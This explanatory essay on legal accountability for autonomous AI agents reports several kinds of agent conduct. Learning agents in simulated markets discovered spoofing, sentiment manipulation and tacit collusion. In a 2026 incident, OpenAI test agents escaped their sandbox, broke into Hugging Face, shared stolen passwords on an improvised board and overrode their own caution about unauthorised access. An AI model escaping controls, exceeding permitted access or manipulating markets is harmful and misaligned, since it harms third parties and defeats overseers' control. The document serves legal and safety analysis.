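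Robinhood, a US brokerage, already offers a service that lets an AI agent place trades in a customer's account, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC for its views on such services, citing concerns that include market integrity and the accountability of AI developers.

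Coscia's programs were automated too, but they carried out a plan he had already made. Suppose instead that the seller of the 50,000 shares gives them to an agent and tells it only to get the best price. The developer trained the agent by rewarding it for high sale prices, and the agent learned that it gets higher prices when it first places bids and later cancels them. Neither the seller nor the developer knows about the bids. Researchers have used simulated markets to examine the possibility that an agent could learn this tactic.

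The statistical evidence of an autonomous agent's trading could be as strong as it was against Coscia, with almost no bids filled and cancellations just after each sale. But no programmer could testify about a decoy, and nobody would have written a cancellation rule. The records would show what the agent did, but not that any person intended it. Whether the agent could have the required intent is a separate dispute. Even if it could, a court would still need a reason to hold a person or firm responsible.

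Hall's description fits the fraud rules well but is too strong for spoofing. For spoofing, the CFTC requires only an intent to cancel the order, not an intent to mislead. Its examples include placing orders to overload an exchange's quotation system or to delay someone else's trade, which need not deceive anyone. An intent to cancel is easier to look for in a machine because it concerns what the agent will do with its own order, not what it wants others to believe. This narrows the problem Hall describes but does not remove it, because a court would still have to decide whether a learned tendency to cancel counts as an intent.

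One response is to keep the present rules and look harder for a human purpose. As with the furniture shop's deposits, a jury could infer a purpose if the developer understood the pattern and kept the agent running. This seems sound, but it doesn't address developers who never check what their agents are doing.

Regulators could pursue some of those developers under the anti-fraud rules that require only recklessness. Releasing an agent that can place thousands of orders, with no check on how many it cancels, might depart far enough from ordinary care to count as reckless. The argument would be stronger once such behaviour was widely known, because the danger would then be hard to miss. It would fail against a firm that had tested its agent carefully and missed the problem. Many cases would therefore depend on what a firm must do to supervise its agents.

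Criminal cases are harder. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) doubt federal officials' confidence that existing law is adequate. They explain that a US company's criminal liability normally depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, and when an AI agent acts, there may be no employee who had that intent. They expect that prosecutors may turn to civil statutes in the meantime and that legislatures may eventually fill the gap.

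Congress could also adopt a civil rule like the European one, under which the agent's bids could be a breach because they were likely to mislead. The rule would apply to careful firms as well as careless ones. But simply removing intent from the US spoofing statute would be a mistake. The Seventh Circuit relied partly on the intent requirement when it held that the statute did not invite arbitrary enforcement. Without that requirement, a ban on orders that traders later cancel could cover most high-frequency trading. An effects-based rule would need its own limits, such as a minimum size for the misleading signal and a defence for genuine orders.

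In his final article, Hall focuses less on who acted than on which system produced the outcome and who put it into the market. For the 50,000 shares, the responsible party could be the developer, the brokerage that offered the agent or the seller who used it, so this approach still needs a rule for choosing among them. Hall returned to the subject after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without human instruction. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, he considers whether anything could substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime.

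Hall wants Congress to act promptly and not leave the answer to trial-and-error enforcement, which he says was the approach to cryptocurrency. The two futures cases give his view some support because they took years to resolve. Coscia's trading ended in 2011, and the appeals court ruled in 2017. DRW learned only in late 2018 that its bids from 2011 had been lawful. But the cases also show that courts can work out difficult distinctions from evidence.

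## What learning agents do in simulated markets

The developer of the imaginary agent with 50,000 shares to sell rewarded it for high prices, and it learned that false bids raised them, although nobody had told it to mislead other traders. Researchers have let real agents trade in simulated markets to test whether they learn such tactics. Most of these agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Several learned to manipulate prices, but only in markets where manipulation was profitable. The evidence on collusion is harder to interpret, partly because researchers disagree about what the word means.

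### An agent that discovered spoofing

An early demonstration, *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), simulated a market with 1,010 ordinary traders. Of these, 500 placed orders at random around a private valuation of the share, and 500 traded whenever the price differed from their own valuation. The other ten were fast traders who predicted short-term price movements from the order book, so false bids could mislead them.

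To build a spoofing detector, Byrd first wrote a program that spoofed deliberately. The program bought shares, placed bids just below the best bid, waited for the fast traders to push up the price, then sold the shares and cancelled the bids. Byrd then trained a neural network on records from this program and from honest traders. Because each action is harmless alone, the detector examines 20 consecutive actions and gives them a score between 0 and 1. A simple honest strategy scored 0.000 and a simple spoofing strategy scored 0.842. In these experiments, "spoofing" means a high score from this detector. The experiments did not measure intent to cancel, which US law requires.

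Byrd then replaced the handwritten program with learning agents whose only goal was profit after small transaction costs. A restricted agent could buy at the market price, sell or wait, but could not cancel orders. It made an average of $405 a day and scored about zero. An unconstrained agent could also leave bids in the order book and cancel or replace them. It made $61,764 a day with bids for 2,500 shares, and between $23,644 and $120,997 at other sizes. Its average score across all sizes was 0.755, although Byrd did not steer it towards spoofing.

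Two ways of guiding the agent reduced the detector's scores. In reward shaping, Byrd multiplied the reward for a profitable sale by one minus the detector's score, so a sale ending a sequence that scored 0.9 earned a tenth of the usual reward. In action reranking, the software added each possible next action to the agent's recent record, scored the result, and made high-scoring actions less likely.

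| Agent | Average daily profit | Detector score | Average daily loss of each slower order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, cannot cancel | $405 | About 0 | $1,776 |
| Unconstrained | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Guided by action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |
| Guided by reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |

The last column covers nine of the ten fast traders and excludes the one closest to the exchange. Together, the ten lost about $7 million a day to the unconstrained agent's tactics. The agent kept less than 1% of this, and the rest went to the thousand other traders. An agent's profit can therefore be a poor measure of the damage it does, which matters when a penalty depends on scale.

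Byrd concludes that the guided agents made good profits without learning to spoof. The detector's scores support this, but other traders' losses raise a doubt. The slower order-book traders lost about 47 times as much to the guided agents as to the restricted one. The guided agents had more ways to trade, which may explain part of the gap. But the same detector both guided and scored them, so they may have found a way to mislead other traders that it did not recognise. Byrd accepts that guidance can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises. Scoring the agents with a second, separately trained detector would have been a better test.

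### What makes spoofing worth learning

Spoofing was profitable in Byrd's market because ten traders reacted to the order book. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas examined whether real markets offer the same opportunity. They studied a market maker, a trader who posts both bids and offers and earns the spread between them. They calculated the market maker's best strategy instead of relying on the behaviour of one particular algorithm, reasoning that any algorithm that learns well should arrive at that strategy.

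The market maker's objective in the model rewards profit and penalizes holding a large stock of shares. Spoofing is not one of its possible actions and appears only as a sequence, in which the market maker places a large order on one side of the book and then an order on the other side, which is now more likely to be filled.

Spoofing is worthwhile only if a large order can tilt the order book and other traders react. Traders did react on Nasdaq in April 2023, when orders to buy Apple shares at the market price arrived 0.525 times a second if bids far outweighed offers, and 0.060 times a second if offers far outweighed bids. If the spread were zero, the algorithm would not learn to spoof. Spoofing also carries the risk that somebody will accept the large order before the algorithm cancels it, so the more willing the market maker is to hold unwanted shares, the more often its best strategy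 involves spoofing. For every stock that Cartea and colleagues considered, spoofing was part of the best strategy over some range of risk tolerance. When two market makers' algorithms learned while trading against each other, they could also learn to coordinate their spoofing.

These results describe an opportunity, not what any agent has done on Nasdaq. The calculation assumes that traders would react to a false order much as they do to the imbalances in the data, and a practical algorithm may never find the best strategy.

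One finding also fits badly with the US definition of spoofing. Sometimes the market maker benefits when another trader accepts its large order, because the tilted book helps it resell the shares quickly. An order meant to trade is hard to describe as one placed with the intent to cancel, even though it misleads other traders in the same way. The European test, which asks whether an order gives a false signal, would probably cover it more easily.

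### Moving prices with posts

An agent can also mislead other traders with words. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, connected a trading agent to a small language model that wrote social media posts. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose how many shares to buy or sell and set the mood of a post as a number from −1 to 1. Software turned the number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and prompted the language model to write a post in that mood. A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their tone. Both traded against historical Nasdaq orders that the simulation replayed.

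The agent had no information about what effect its number had, and its only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio. In the comparison runs, it traded alongside the second trader but could not post. When it could post, its average profit was 50% higher, rising from about $533 to $803 a day, and it did better in seven of the nine securities. The second trader's losses grew by 14%.

Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence the other trader for its own benefit. The result is suggestive, but the size of the effect is uncertain because daily profits varied by well over $1,000 in most of the securities, and Byrd tested the agent on the same hour of trading it had learned from. The other trader's extra loss was only about $2.50 a day, so nearly all the agent's extra profit came from the replayed orders, which could not respond to the agent. Real readers might also learn to ignore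 an account whose posts kept costing them money. Byrd kept the posts on an isolated, simulated feed to avoid accidentally committing securities fraud.

### Moving prices with trades alone

Two studies from July 2026 removed both the false bids and the posts. Their agents could manipulate the price only by trading.

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026), an agent had 21 steps to trade and had to begin and end with no shares. Buying pushed the price up and selling pushed it down, but doubling the size of an order much less than doubled its effect on the price. A trader in such a market can raise the price with a series of modest purchases, then sell everything in one large order before that sale has had its full effect on the price. After 500 practice rounds, the agent did this, buying for 20 steps and selling on the last.

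The researchers then tested the strategy in 1,000 new simulations at each of three levels of volatility (how much the price moves at random). It made a small but statistically significant profit at the low and intermediate levels, but its average profit at the high level was indistinguishable from zero. This weakens the result considerably, because the high level was the one they had estimated from Microsoft shares.

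The agent's reward also differed from its profit, because the formula credited the agent with the price of each share it bought, whereas a real buyer pays that price. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first and bought back later, which is equally profitable in their model. The agent did learn a manipulative strategy, but the mismatch makes this weaker evidence about agents whose only goal is to make money. Tsaknaki and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can find manipulation that a market already permits, but does not create it where none is possible.

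In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) placed one large investor among 20,000 small ones who tended to buy after the price had risen. An evolutionary search tried many versions of the small neural network that controlled the large investor and kept those with the highest final returns. The resulting investor traded in a cycle of about 222 days, in which it bought for around 26 days, pushed the price up for 38, sold for 130 and then let the market settle. It completed between eight and eleven cycles in 2,000 trading days and earned 37.7% on average, and 51% in the best of 20 runs.

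The model's rules let the investor raise the price by placing buy and sell orders at the same time, a practice called wash trading. When the researchers removed that effect, the average return rose slightly, so the strategy did not depend on it. The strategy depended much more on how prices respond to orders. The cycles could sustain themselves when price movements grew with the square root of the order's size, but not when they grew in direct proportion to it. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that real markets are closer to the square-root rule for large orders. The model's small investors, however, followed one fixed rule for 2,000 days and never learned from their losses.

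### Collusion without an agreement

Collusion, unlike manipulation, requires at least two agents, which hold back from competing with each other. In a trading market, they can do this by trading less on what they know. Suppose two funds both know that a share is worth more than its price. Each fund's purchases push the price towards the true value and reduce the profit for both. In a standard model of such trading, two funds acting as a cartel would each trade about a quarter less than they would in competition, and earn an eighth more.

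In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the well-informed traders in a similar model with learning algorithms. The market also contained traders who bought and sold at random, investors who ignored short-term news, and a market maker who set the price. The algorithms could not communicate, and each pursued its own profit. Across a wide range of conditions, they still earned more than they would have by competing. The market became less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price, and prices reflected less of the algorithms' information.

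They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that Byrd's 2022 agents also used. The program keeps a table with an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. After every action, it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (latest profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on new experience and ρ is the weight on future profits. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random.

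Dou and colleagues found that this procedure can lead to collusion in two ways. One resembles a classic cartel. When there is little random trading and many investors ignore the news, the last price is a good sign of how aggressively the informed traders traded. The algorithms learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a large one. If one algorithm traded aggressively while the others were cautious, it would move the price sharply, and the others' aggressive trading would then reduce its profits. The economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

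In noisier markets, or where few investors ignored the news, the algorithms kept their orders small because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose, ignoring future profits, that a large order earns $10 on average, a small one earns $6, and the learning rate α is 0.1. One unlucky large order that loses $90 cuts the algorithm's estimate for large orders from $10 to zero. The algorithm then switches to small orders and rarely tries a large one again, so it seldom corrects the estimate. A lucky large order that earns $110 raises the estimate to $20, but the algorithm keeps placing large orders and ordinary results soon correct it. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates. Since luck affects large orders more, every algorithm comes to favour small ones, and they all benefit from the reduced competition. The economists call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity".

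In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial author Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the economists say that their algorithms had no agreement, communication or intent. For over-pruning, this is a fair criticism. Algorithms that have wrongly given up on large orders are not cooperating in any ordinary sense, and Dou and colleagues concede that a leading earlier study might not have counted this as collusion. The price-trigger strategy is closer to the usual meaning, because the algorithms respond to a defector in a way that makes defection unattractive. Brown's objection does not change the harm to the market, but it does identify the legal difficulty, since US competition enforcement looks for communication or evidence of shared intent, and neither kind of algorithm provides either.

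*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a later paper by the same three economists, studies algorithms that plan ahead in a market where some investors buy because prices are rising. The algorithms learned to buy together when good news arrived, push the price well above the share's value and then sell together. This is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion because each algorithm has an incentive to deviate once a bubble is large, and the others have little means of punishing one that keeps a large bubble from forming. The algorithms still sustained it when enough investors followed the trend. The finding depends heavily on those investors, just as Zhou and colleagues' result depends on how prices respond to orders.

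### Testing whether anyone enforces a cartel

High profits alone are not enough to distinguish a cartel from a group of traders who have all learned the same bad habit. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (October 2026), Tran and Yu devised a direct test. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cheat for a single period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Both versions used the same random numbers, so nearly all the difference came from the cheating. The rival is enforcing the cartel if its response makes cheating unprofitable.

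Tran and Yu applied the test to a trading market and to a game in which two firms set prices. Q-learning programs punished cheating in the pricing game. In the main trading runs, they traded so cautiously that they closed 86% of the gap between competition and a cartel, but the rival did not react to cheating, and cheating paid. Tran and Yu attributed this to over-pruning. With less noise, the rival reacted weakly, but cheating still paid. These results do not refute the price-trigger finding, because Dou and colleagues had said it required investors who ignore the news, and Tran and Yu's market had none.

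Language models showed even less sign of punishing rivals for cheating. One small model, trained by trading against copies of itself, earned about 15% more than the competitive profit, roughly what a cartel would earn. It had learned to order the number of shares that matched the asset value given in its instructions. It ignored its rival's cheating and traded the same way when it had no rival. None of the untrained models punished cheating in the trading market unless the researchers told them to. Of nine untrained agents in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions.

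A small model trained to set prices against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high. The same model learned to match price cuts when its training rival kept undercutting it. When each version was paired with a copy of itself, both pairs charged the same high price and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so a regulator with only the firms' prices and profits could not have told them apart. But the version trained against the copying rival ignored price cuts, so a competitor could have undercut it profitably. The version trained against the undercutting rival matched cuts, and in four of nine training runs its response was strong enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable.

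The models' written responses were also a poor guide to whether they would retaliate. Some open-weight models, whose parameters are public, wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. GPT-5.2 wrote about them in 46% of its responses and matched price cuts. An investigator who finds talk of retaliation in an agent's records should therefore check whether the agent acts on it.

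The audit could miss an agent that punishes only repeated cheating. Tran and Yu also trained only small models, and they warn that their results do not show that trading systems already in use are safe.

### Evidence of purpose and evidence from live markets

An agent like Byrd's could leave a record of cancelled orders much like Coscia's, even though its developer wanted only profit. Simulation can provide better evidence of what such orders are for. A developer could run the agent again without the traders who react to the order book. If the agent then stopped placing the bids it had always cancelled, that would show the bids had depended on other traders' reactions. Market records cannot provide this comparison because the market ran only once. Simulation cannot determine, however, whether such an agent intends to cancel in the legal sense.

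Published results like these also make it harder for a firm to argue that such behaviour was unforeseeable. Cartea and colleagues note that European rules already require firms to test trading algorithms for unintended behaviour.

How far the results apply to real markets is less certain. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum in 2026, argues that they are quite credible because human volunteers may behave differently in a laboratory, but an algorithm cannot detect that it is in one. This is a good answer to doubts about the algorithms, at least the simple ones, but not to doubts about the other traders in the simulations. In Byrd's 2022 simulation, nine of these traders each lost three-quarters of a million dollars a day and kept the same strategy, which no real firm would do for long.

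Learning algorithms trade in real markets. Dou and colleagues report that the Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, and that major digital platforms have begun to run such trading bots. But Goldstein says that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they can learn little about the algorithms' effects from market records. Public data are also usually anonymous, and researchers need to link orders to the same trader to identify a spoofing sequence.

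The best evidence from live markets therefore concerns either the opportunity to spoof, as in the Nasdaq data, or traders whom nobody has identified as learning agents. Cartea and colleagues cite a 2013 study of the Korea Exchange, whose records did identify individual traders. Spoofers there earned substantial extra profits and tended to target smaller companies and more volatile shares.

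## Break-ins by AI agents and the law on computer crime

Break-ins by AI agents have left better evidence than trades by learning agents, which market records rarely identify. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and both companies published detailed accounts. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. This makes prosecution difficult, because the main US and UK hacking offences require a person who intended the access or knew that it was unauthorised.

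### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled certain safeguards to measure the full extent of its models' hacking ability. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. They worked on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. On 8 July agents reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in one of OpenAI's internal services. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks and went looking for them.

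Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but some had read online that the test also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

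Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They took full control of at least one machine, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the company's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently connected to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company found no tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update on 28 July that the agents also used four accounts on four other services.

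Published figures for the size and length of the attack differ, partly because they measure different things. Hugging Face first counted more than 17,000 events and later recovered about 17,600 actions, which ran from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Those four and a half days include the agents' escape from OpenAI's systems, and the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's. The timeline attributes everything to one agent, but OpenAI's records show many agents, working on separate tests, that shared passwords and discoveries on an improvised message board. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, puts their number in the hundreds.

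Hugging Face's automated monitoring caught the intrusion. The company disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating after an alert about strange activity in its own systems. A day later its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. California says in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. According to the technical report, both companies contributed to the discovery. On either account, OpenAI realised that its agents were behind the intrusion a week after it ended.

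Anthropic, a rival developer, made a similar disclosure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Anthropic's Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

### Intent to enter and recklessness about damage

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its broadest offence covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information. The agents' conduct meets most of this description, except that no person intended the access. The agents copied private code and data, and Hugging Face had not given them access. Finding a working password on the public internet does not give anyone permission to use it.

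The Act also contains offences of damaging a computer, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar structure.

| Offence | State of mind about the access or act | State of mind about damage |
|---|---|---|
| US: obtaining information | Intends unauthorised access | No damage needed |
| US: damage by sending code or commands | Knows they are sending it | Intends the damage |
| US: reckless damage | Intends unauthorised access | Reckless |
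| US: causing damage and loss | Intends unauthorised access | None, but both must occur |
| UK: unauthorised access | Intends access and knows it is unauthorised | No damage needed |
| UK: impairing a computer | Knows the act is unauthorised | Intends impairment or is reckless about it |

The US offence of reckless damage therefore has two mental elements: the unauthorised access must be intentional, but recklessness is enough for the damage. A student who breaks into a hospital's network to read the staff rota, aware that his crude software might crash it, commits the offence if the network crashes. He meant to get in and knowingly risked the damage. A contractor hired by the hospital to attack a copy of its network might mistype the address and crash the real one. She may have been reckless too, since she knew the software was dangerous and didn't check where she was sending it. But she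 has not committed the offence, because she never meant to enter the real network.

On the published facts, OpenAI's staff resemble the contractor. They wanted the agents to break into targets the company had set up, and they tried to keep the agents away from everything else. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who opened an inquiry in September, called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Even if a court agreed with him, that would settle only the leaders' state of mind about damage.

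It is also uncertain how much damage the agents did under the Act, which defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Agents changed a private code repository and started their own programs on Hugging Face's computers, but the company never used the changed code. The cost of investigating and rebuilding counts as loss, which the Act defines separately.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, The Record reported. This is of limited help to OpenAI because the Act does not require malice. A curious student who means no harm can still intend to enter a network without permission.

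### The Morris worm

Schneier, a security specialist, asked why the US government was not charging OpenAI and how the incident differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". The comparison is useful because a court had to decide whether it mattered that the worm's author had not expected the harm it caused.

Robert Morris was a graduate student at Cornell who wanted to expose weak security on computer networks. In November 1988 he released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. To keep it from being noticed, he made it check each computer for an existing copy before installing itself. Administrators could have blocked it by faking the sign of an existing copy, so Morris made it install itself one time in seven even when it seemed to find one. The program checked computers far more often than he had expected. Copies multiplied until computers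 crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and cleaning up cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site.

A jury convicted Robert Morris under an earlier version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That version covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and caused a loss of at least $1,000 by preventing their proper use. Morris argued that prosecutors also had to prove he intended the harm. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. The court left in place his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

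The ruling would prevent OpenAI from arguing in its defence that it expected less damage. It also answers a possible argument about authorisation. Morris had accounts on some of the computers and said that he had merely exceeded his permission. The court replied that he had used their mail and directory programs for something unrelated to their intended function. The agents similarly used features that Hugging Face offers to the public to get into its private systems.

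The analogy fails on intent, the element that matters most. Morris deliberately released a program he had written to enter other people's computers and misjudged only how far and how fast it would spread, whereas OpenAI misjudged whether its agents could get out at all. The cases would match if Morris had kept the worm on an isolated network and then learned that it had escaped. The 1991 ruling does not cover that situation, but its reasoning favours the defence, because the judges relied on a Senate report explaining that Congress had chosen the word "intentional" to exclude mistaken, inadvertent or careless access.

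### What OpenAI's staff knew

A prosecutor would therefore look for someone at OpenAI who knew where the agents were going and let them continue. The company's own reports describe several warnings. In May an agent in a training run used a stranger's publicly exposed password for Hugging Face to look for a missing file. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken over the service they were using as a message board. OpenAI repaired it, revoked the agents' passwords and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

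This is good evidence of carelessness, and it may be evidence of recklessness, because by 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents could defeat some of its controls. It is weak evidence that anyone intended the agents to access Hugging Face. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or its significance, and that they repaired the flaws they knew about before restarting, which people who want their agents to get out don't usually do.

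A jury could infer intent if an engineer had read the message board on 10 July, when an agent posted 14 Hugging Face passwords there, and had decided to let the test run to see what happened next. It could draw the same inference about the developer who notices that an agent is splitting cash deposits and lets it continue. Nothing that OpenAI has published shows that an engineer did this, but its account doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI had good reason to present its staff as surprised.

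Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, sued OpenAI in September, alleging that the company failed to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. California says in its complaint that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. Earlier cases could matter a great deal because staff who knew that agents had already entered outsiders' systems would find it harder to call the next entry unexpected, though even that knowledge would first show recklessness rather than intent.

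The agents wrote messages that would be incriminating if a person had written them. One wrote that using a leaked password against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then added "Yet goal solution". Another paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and a different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. It is disputed whether text like this can amount to a legal state of mind. Even if it can, neither statute provides for an AI agent as a defendant, and no published evidence shows that any employee read these messages at the time.

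### Knowledge under the UK statute

Under UK law, a person commits the offence of unauthorised access if they cause a computer to perform a function, intend by this to gain access to a program or data, and know at the time that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so someone who tells an agent to break into any company it can is guilty even if they never learn which one it targeted.

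The offence of impairing a computer fits agents more closely. Parliament defined an "act" to include a series of acts, and doing an act to include causing one to be done, so a prosecutor could treat thousands of commands as one act. The person need only be reckless about the impairment but must know that the act is unauthorised, so the careless tester is not guilty, for much the same reason as in the United States. A more serious version of the offence, for acts that cause or risk serious damage to the economy, the environment, human welfare or national security, also requires that knowledge. Its maximum sentence is 14 years, or life in the gravest cases.

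The UK and the US could treat a tester differently if she sees an agent enter a stranger's system, stops it, and then restarts it expecting it to go back but hoping it won't. The UK impairment offence requires only that she know the act is unauthorised and be reckless about the harm, while US prosecutors would have to persuade a jury that she intended the access. The UK statute also requires a significant link with the UK, so it may not apply to the Hugging Face intrusion.

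A warning from someone else's test would be weaker evidence against her. Suppose a laboratory tests an agent with internet access, and the agent unexpectedly submits malicious code to a real software project. When the staff replay the scenario and tell the agent that the project belongs to a real, unrelated person, it attacks just as often.

If the staff publish this result, a second laboratory that reads it will have good reason to expect that telling a similar agent about a real victim may not stop the agent. If that laboratory still gave such an agent open internet access and harm followed, the published result would support a finding that the laboratory was reckless, but it would not prove that the laboratory knew a particular act was unauthorised.

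### Agents that enter with a user's permission

The dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity is about authorisation rather than intent. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's equivalent. It also accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer has the same permission as the customer.

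Perplexity's purpose is clear because it built the agent to enter Amazon accounts. Amazon had told Perplexity in writing that it objected, so the court must decide whose permission counts. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win because the agent had the users' permission but not Amazon's, and she ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of password-protected accounts. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

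The closest precedent supports Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company collecting data from Facebook accounts with the users' consent no longer had authorised access once Facebook had sent it a letter telling it to stop. Perplexity can answer that a shopper's agent does what the shopper could do by hand, whereas Power Ventures used the accounts to promote its own service. The distinction is reasonable, but the ruling depended mainly on whether Facebook, as the owner of the computers, had withdrawn permission.

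A ruling for Amazon would make many useful agents unlawful wherever a website objected to them. It would have little bearing on OpenAI's case, because OpenAI does not claim that anyone gave its agents permission to enter Hugging Face's internal systems. A firm can be easier to hold liable under a hacking law when its agent behaves exactly as designed than when its agent unexpectedly does something far more serious.

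### Suits and investigations

By early December 2026, the press had reported no criminal charges over the Hugging Face intrusion. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that lawyers and policymakers disagreed over whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, rely on consumer regulators or pass new laws.

LASST sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, which allows civil suits as well as prosecutions. The law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a system or causes someone or something else to access it. It fits the case better than the federal offence because it requires knowledge, not purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group also relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".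 That law removes a defence, but on its face it does not remove the need to prove knowledge under the computer-crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

State officials have mostly avoided the problem by using other laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). A coalition of 15 states demanded information from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had served its own subpoena, a year after approving OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure.

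California went further and sued on 16 November. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. This theory doesn't require that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory faces.

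The state also wants $2,500 for each violation, and the total could depend heavily on how the court counts them. The penalty would be $44 million if each of the 17,600 actions were a violation, and $2,500 if the whole intrusion were one. Neither count seems likely, because part of the case concerns what OpenAI told the public, and a court might instead count misleading statements or the people who relied on them.

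The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales on developers of general-purpose models that break its rules intentionally or negligently. The violation would be a failure to assess and reduce risk, not the hacking itself, and negligence is much easier to prove than an intent to break in.

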